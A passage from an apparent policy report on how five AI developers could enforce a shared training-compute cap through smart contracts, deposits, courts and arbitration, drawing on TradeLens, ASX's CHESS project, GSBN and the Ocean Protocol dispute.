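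The developers could partly solve this by separating the power to pause the contract from the power to move money. Two keyholders might be able to pause it for two weeks, while moving the deposits would take four signatures and a month's notice. The pause would also have to stop the countdown to the return of the deposits. Otherwise B could bribe two keyholders to keep the contract paused until its deposit was due back.

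They could also limit where the money can go. If the keyholders could send the deposits only to a bank that all five had chosen in advance, with instructions to apply the original terms, a bribe would no longer buy B's release directly. B might try to influence the bank instead, but a bank has more to lose than an anonymous token holder, and a court can give it orders.

Courts can punish a keyholder who takes a bribe and order others to correct a mistake, but they have much less power over a contract that nobody can change. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the example of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments on Ethereum. In 2024, a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the contracts continued to run. US sanctions did sharply reduce their use, because intermediaries complied. A five-developer contract with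 no override would be just as hard to correct, so the developers can rely on courts only if someone keeps the power to carry out court orders.

### Conditions for legitimate rule by protocol

Hu and Rong argue that software rules may be the only direct way to control AI systems that have no identifiable operator, or whose operator can't stop them. They add that relying on these rules would give a lot of power to the people who design ledgers, maintain the software or make the chips, often with less democratic oversight than a regulator has. They set four conditions for using that power legitimately.

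- Legitimacy. The people who set the rules need proper authority to do so. Token votes are a doubtful source of it, because wealthy holders dominate them, few people take part, and those without tokens have no say.
- Contestability. People must be able to challenge, revise and override the rules through a fair process, such as an upgrade procedure or an expiry date.
- Transparency. The rules need an explanation that people can understand, including the values and compromises behind them. Publishing the code isn't enough.
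- Non-domination. No designer, rich token holder or group of operators should be able to use the system to exercise arbitrary power over others.

Bittensor does fairly well on transparency, since it publishes its code and a description of the keyholders' powers. It does badly on contestability, because people outside the Triumvirate have no formal way to reverse a decision. It also falls short on non-domination because two people can change the rules for everyone else, whether or not Dare was right about Steeves.

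The last condition can conflict with contestability. If nobody can change a rule, people are protected from the keyholders but stuck with any mistakes in it. Allowing revisions gives power to whoever controls the revision process. Hu and Rong accept that no existing proposal fully satisfies all four conditions, and they expect a workable system to need institutions around the software.

Their case for software rules is weaker for the five developers, which are known companies with offices and assets that a court can reach. But the four conditions still apply. The developers could meet the first condition among themselves by all signing the agreement. They could also explain its terms in plain language, let it expire after a year, and give the override keys to people whom no single member can appoint or dismiss. But they could not give themselves authority over anyone else. If the agreement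 affected a sixth developer, or the public relied on the cap for its safety, that developer or the public would also need a way to challenge how the five used their power.

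## Getting rivals to join, stay and answer to courts

A sixth developer, F, that never signs the agreement has no deposit to lose and no duty to admit inspectors. F can train a model above the cap without breaking any promise, however well the five write their rules. The five may therefore need F to join, and they certainly need each other to stay. Competing companies have tried to share ledgers before, with mixed results.

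### TradeLens

Moving a shipping container can involve more than 40 organisations, many of which exchange paper documents. In 2018 IBM and Maersk, then the world's largest container carrier, announced TradeLens, a permissioned ledger for sharing this information electronically. An IBM consultant estimated that Maersk's own traffic gave TradeLens data on nearly 20% of the world's containers from the start.

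Rival carriers worried about what Maersk might learn from their data. *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues, 2022) quotes an interviewee who said a common question was "Why should I join something that IBM has built for Mærsk?" Maersk responded by moving its part of the project into a separate company with its own staff and systems. The partners also set up an advisory board of customers and let other carriers run computers that kept the ledger. Five of the six largest carriers eventually joined.

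On 29 November 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, which had processed over 70 million containers according to ISG's *Foundational blockchain founders as TradeLens shuts down*. Maersk (2022) said the platform worked but wasn't commercially viable because it hadn't achieved "full global industry collaboration".

That explanation reflects better on Maersk than saying customers wouldn't pay enough, but outside accounts broadly support it. Najati (2025), in *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, blames weak participation, unclear governance and fears about confidentiality. The main problems seem to have been incentives and control. The ledger could assure carriers that Maersk hadn't altered their records, but they also cared about who owned the platform and who would profit from it.

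Giving rivals more control can also let them block changes. A shipping analyst told Jovanovic and colleagues that if carriers had a veto, some would block further progress once they had what they wanted. The analyst said this had happened at INTTRA, a booking portal that seven carriers founded in 2000. The five developers would run the same risk if every change to their agreement needed all five votes.

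### The Australian exchange

ASX, which operates Australia's main stock exchange, had less persuading to do because brokers already depended on its CHESS system to settle trades and record share ownership. It began a project to replace CHESS with a ledger in 2016–17 and planned to launch the new system in April 2023, according to *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) from ASIC, the Australian financial regulator.

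Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) found that sending each transaction to the ledger and back caused delays. The system was supposed to process many transactions at once, but it had to process trades that changed the same shareholding one at a time. Combining trades into batches helped only partly, because the software limited batch size.

Suppliers had delivered 63% of the planned software for testing, but the redesign would affect about 45% of the functions already delivered. Accenture also questioned the purpose of the consensus layer, because ASX was the central operator and maintained the data's integrity itself.

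ASX paused the project on 17 November 2022 and announced that it would write off A$245–255 million before tax (ASX, 2022). The technology suited the task poorly, but management was also at fault. ASX and its main supplier, Digital Asset, had different views of how much progress they had made. Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project* cites an analysis that attributes the failure to poor project management from the project's conception onwards. ASX then chose an existing product from Tata Consultancy Services (Markets Media, *ASX announces plan for Release 2 of CHESS project*). The first part went live on 20 April 2026.

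### Ocean Protocol leaves an alliance

The projects Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in March 2024 and planned to unify their separate tokens. Holders of Ocean's token, OCEAN, could convert it into Fetch.ai's, FET. On 9 October 2025, Ocean withdrew its directors and resigned "effective immediately", according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

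Ocean said it needed to manage its token's economics independently. Forkast reports that Ocean said it left because Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of unauthorised and opaque transfers.

Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping $120 million in Fetch.ai tokens* gives figures from Bubblemaps, a company that traces tokens, suggesting that Ocean converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET, then worth $191 million. By 14 October, nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or a private trading service. Owners often make such transfers before selling, but these transfers don't prove that the tokens were sold.

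Anyone could follow the tokens on the ledger, but it couldn't show whether Ocean had the right to move them, which depended on what the partners had agreed. As in Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor, the problem was control, because the partners had tied their tokens together while each kept the power to leave overnight.

### A consortium that is still running

The Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN), which began in 2021 as a Hong Kong non-profit, also lets shipping rivals exchange documents through a permissioned ledger, and it has outlived TradeLens. Its carriers include Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express, which had also joined TradeLens, so a general distrust of shared ledgers can't explain why TradeLens failed.

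*Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN)*, the network's project description, credits its non-profit structure with letting competitors work together. GSBN's chief executive, Bertrand Chen, told Ledger Insights that he considered TradeLens a business failure rather than a failure of blockchain. Chen has an interest in that view because he runs a blockchain network, but the two networks' overlapping membership supports it.

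GSBN was still expanding in 2026. It connected to an Indian document platform in May (IQAX, 2026) and appointed the shipping association BIMCO to its board in September (BIMCO, 2026). But in December 2025 the project description still listed its exchange for electronic bills of lading (documents that can carry the right to collect a cargo) as a pilot, so GSBN's success is partial.

Shipping companies also have less need to join a single network now. In June 2026, the container-shipping standards body DCSA (2026) announced that five other platforms had adopted common rules for exchanging electronic bills. The five developers could similarly agree on a standard format for training logs and each keep their own logs, but that wouldn't make anyone accept the cap.

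GSBN's members benefit as soon as they exchange documents, while members of the five-developer agreement must give something up. GSBN is therefore good evidence that rivals can share a ledger, but weak evidence that they would use one to restrain themselves.

### One owner behind several members

Ledger Insights' *Shipping blockchain network GSBN adds Portbase, ICTSI and Westport as members* lists eight founding investors, three of which belong to the Chinese shipping group COSCO. Their ties to COSCO are public, and large groups often invest through several companies, but if each investor had one vote, COSCO would have three.

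In a Sybil attack, someone joins a network under several false identities to undermine it. Suppose developer A secretly sets up two companies that join the five-developer agreement. The ledger now has seven computers and can tolerate two dishonest ones, but A controls three.

Tying votes to tokens, or to computing power as Bitcoin does, removes the advantage of extra names. The developers' deposits would also discourage false members, since two more deposits of $833 million each would cost A about $83 million a year at 5% interest. A might still pay that to control a verdict worth billions.

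A signatory can also act through a company that did not sign. Suppose B's owners set up a sister company, which hires some of B's engineers, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations and licenses it to B. B itself has trained nothing above the cap. The three common ways to check who is behind an account or company each establish a different fact.

| Remedy | What it can establish | How B could get round it |
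|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood, such as an iris scan | Each account belongs to a different human being | Ask employees or strangers to lend their identities |
| Legal registration | A court can identify the company and its directors | Register more companies, or hide who owns them |
| Chip ownership | The member controls scarce hardware | Rent chips, or let another company own them |

Proof of personhood suits votes in which each person should count once. It is of little use for the developers, because B has thousands of real employees who could each pass the check. Legal registration is more useful, especially if members must disclose their ultimate owners. Chip registers can then help show when two supposedly separate companies rely on the same hardware.

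The agreement should also cover every company that a signatory controls. Owning more than half of the shares is a clear test of control, but B could avoid it by owning 49% of the sister company and still supply all its chips. A broader rule would forbid B to fund, supply or use any model trained above the cap, whoever trained it. This would close the loophole but lead to more disputes, because someone would have to judge what counts as funding or supplying.

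### Agents that nobody can sue

Identity is harder to establish for AI agents because anyone can create a new one in seconds. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that an agent can't be sued, made to testify or meaningfully fined. Xu proposes that smart contracts hold agents' money and replace the courts. Agents would also build reputations on a ledger and could pledge them as collateral.

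But a contract can take only what the agent has deposited, and an agent that loses its reputation can start again under a new key. If a good reputation costs $5,000 to build, the threat of losing it won't deter a theft of $50,000. Reputation could still work well for small, frequent payments, which are the main use Xu has in mind.

Chan and colleagues suggest linking agents to people or companies, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The owner's name could stay private as long as an authorised body could find it when something went wrong. For large commitments, an agent's dependence on a human sponsor is an advantage because the sponsor has assets and can appear in court, although Xu regards this dependence as a limit on the agent's autonomy. If the five developers let agents negotiate for them, each should state in advance which agents' signatures bind it.

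### What courts add to a deposit

A court can impose penalties that a contract can't. In 2026, an Australian court ordered ASX to pay A$20.5 million for telling investors in February 2022 that the CHESS project was "progressing well", plus A$3 million towards the regulator's costs. In August, a shareholder planned to seek court approval to sue some former officers and directors on the company's behalf, according to Reuters' *ASX shareholder plans to seek court approval to sue former directors* (2026).

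If B falsely told investors that it was keeping to the cap, it might face similar action even if its deposit was safe. The risk of personal liability could also make B's directors more careful, since losing the deposit would affect them only indirectly.

Courts can order companies to hand over documents and make employees testify under oath, a process called discovery in American lawsuits. It could expose emails about a secret run that no chip inspector would find, although a court normally needs some grounds for a claim first.

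Suppose a breach carries a 30% chance of an extra $300 million in damages, or $90 million on average. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of detection, the deposit needed then falls from $833 million to

($400 million − $90 million)/0.48, or about $646 million.

The law can also weaken a deposit. American courts may refuse to enforce a payment for breach that is far greater than any reasonable estimate of the harm. In the earlier two-developer example, a breach by one cost the other $800 million, so an $833 million deposit might be defensible. The $5 billion deposit needed at a 10% chance of detection would be much harder to justify. A smart contract would pay out anyway, but the developer that lost the deposit could sue to get the money back.

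The developers also cannot escape liability by replacing a company with token votes. The US regulator CFTC sued Ooki DAO in 2022 over illegal trading services. The founders had transferred their software to the DAO partly hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. The CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. Nobody defended the DAO, and in June 2023 a judge ruled that it was a legal "person", fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close.

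That ruling is limited as a precedent because nobody argued the other side, and it didn't make individual voters pay the fine. But in a separate case about a theft from the same project, another judge let customers pursue a claim that its token holders were partners, who could each be liable for the losses. The five developers would be safer if a registered non-profit ran their agreement, as one does for GSBN.

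If B keeps its assets in another country, the other four may need that country's courts to enforce a judgment. Arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges, often works better across borders because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty that requires them to enforce most awards. Courts in those countries can still refuse an award that conflicts with public policy, and arbitrators have little power to demand documents from outsiders, such as B's sister company. A deposit is most useful in these cases because the other four already have a claim to money outside B's control.

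### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint cap on AI training could look like a cartel agreement to hold back better products. European Union law includes agreements that limit "technical development" among those it restricts. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

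The developers would argue that their cap protects the public. EU law can allow a restriction if its benefits outweigh its harms, consumers get a fair share of those benefits, and it goes no further than necessary. American courts also weigh the effects of many agreements, but they are wary of claims that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

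The comparison isn't exact, because the engineers had banned competitive bidding altogether, while the developers would limit only one aspect of training. A cap with a clear safety rationale and an expiry date would be easier to defend than an open-ended one. The safest course for the developers would be to obtain legislation that requires or permits the cap, since an official's informal encouragement may not protect them.

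Rival developers that check each other's compliance could also use what they learn about chip purchases and training plans to coordinate prices or products. They should instead send these details to an independent inspector, who would tell the other members only whether each had complied.

### If a sixth developer stays out

TradeLens became more useful as more carriers joined, which gave the remaining carriers some reason to join too. The training cap has the opposite effect, because the more developers accept it, the more F can gain by staying out and building a stronger model than any of them.

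F matters only if it can reach the cap, which would take about 32,000 chips running for all of 2027. If it can, the five need to know how much damage it could do. In the two-developer example, mutual restraint was worth $400 million a year to each member and joining cost about $58 million, leaving a net gain of about $342 million. If competition from F cost each member more than that, the agreement would no longer be worth joining.

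The developers could wait to start until enough others had signed. The Paris climate agreement used a condition like this, taking effect only after at least 55 parties with at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. The developers might require that signatories together control 90% of advanced AI chips. But this would give the last few developers a lot of bargaining power, since each could demand concessions for signing.

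Another option is to lift the cap if an outsider such as F exceeds it. That would make the agreement less risky to join, but the developers would need evidence about F, which has no duty to provide any. B could also secretly finance F's run to free itself from the cap, so this clause would depend on the rules about who controls whom.

The five might try to pressure F by refusing to sell it computing power or by persuading chip makers to do the same. Competition law would probably make such a boycott risky. Governments have more freedom to restrict trade. For example, the treaty protecting the ozone layer restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. A government could also apply the cap to F by law, but only if F were within its jurisdiction.

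### If a government orders a member to leave

A government might order B to train a larger model for military use. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to give priority to orders needed for national defence. It also protects them from liability for damages or penalties that result from obeying. A smart contract could still take B's $833 million for doing what the law required, because its code wouldn't include that protection.

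The developers could allow a member to leave without penalty if a government ordered it to. But this would give B a reason to lobby for such an order, particularly if it had found a profitable use for a larger model. They might instead hold B's deposit while arbitrators examined whether the order was genuine and whether B had sought it. The other four should be free to exceed the cap as soon as B leaves, because otherwise they would be restraining themselves while B trained larger models.

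A secret order would be harder to handle. Every night, B could sign the root of its training log and a statement that it had received no order to break the agreement. If the statements stopped, the others would know that something might have changed, without B having to say what. Some internet companies have used statements like this to warn customers about secret demands for data. But a court might treat B's silence as an illegal disclosure, or a government might order B to keep signing.
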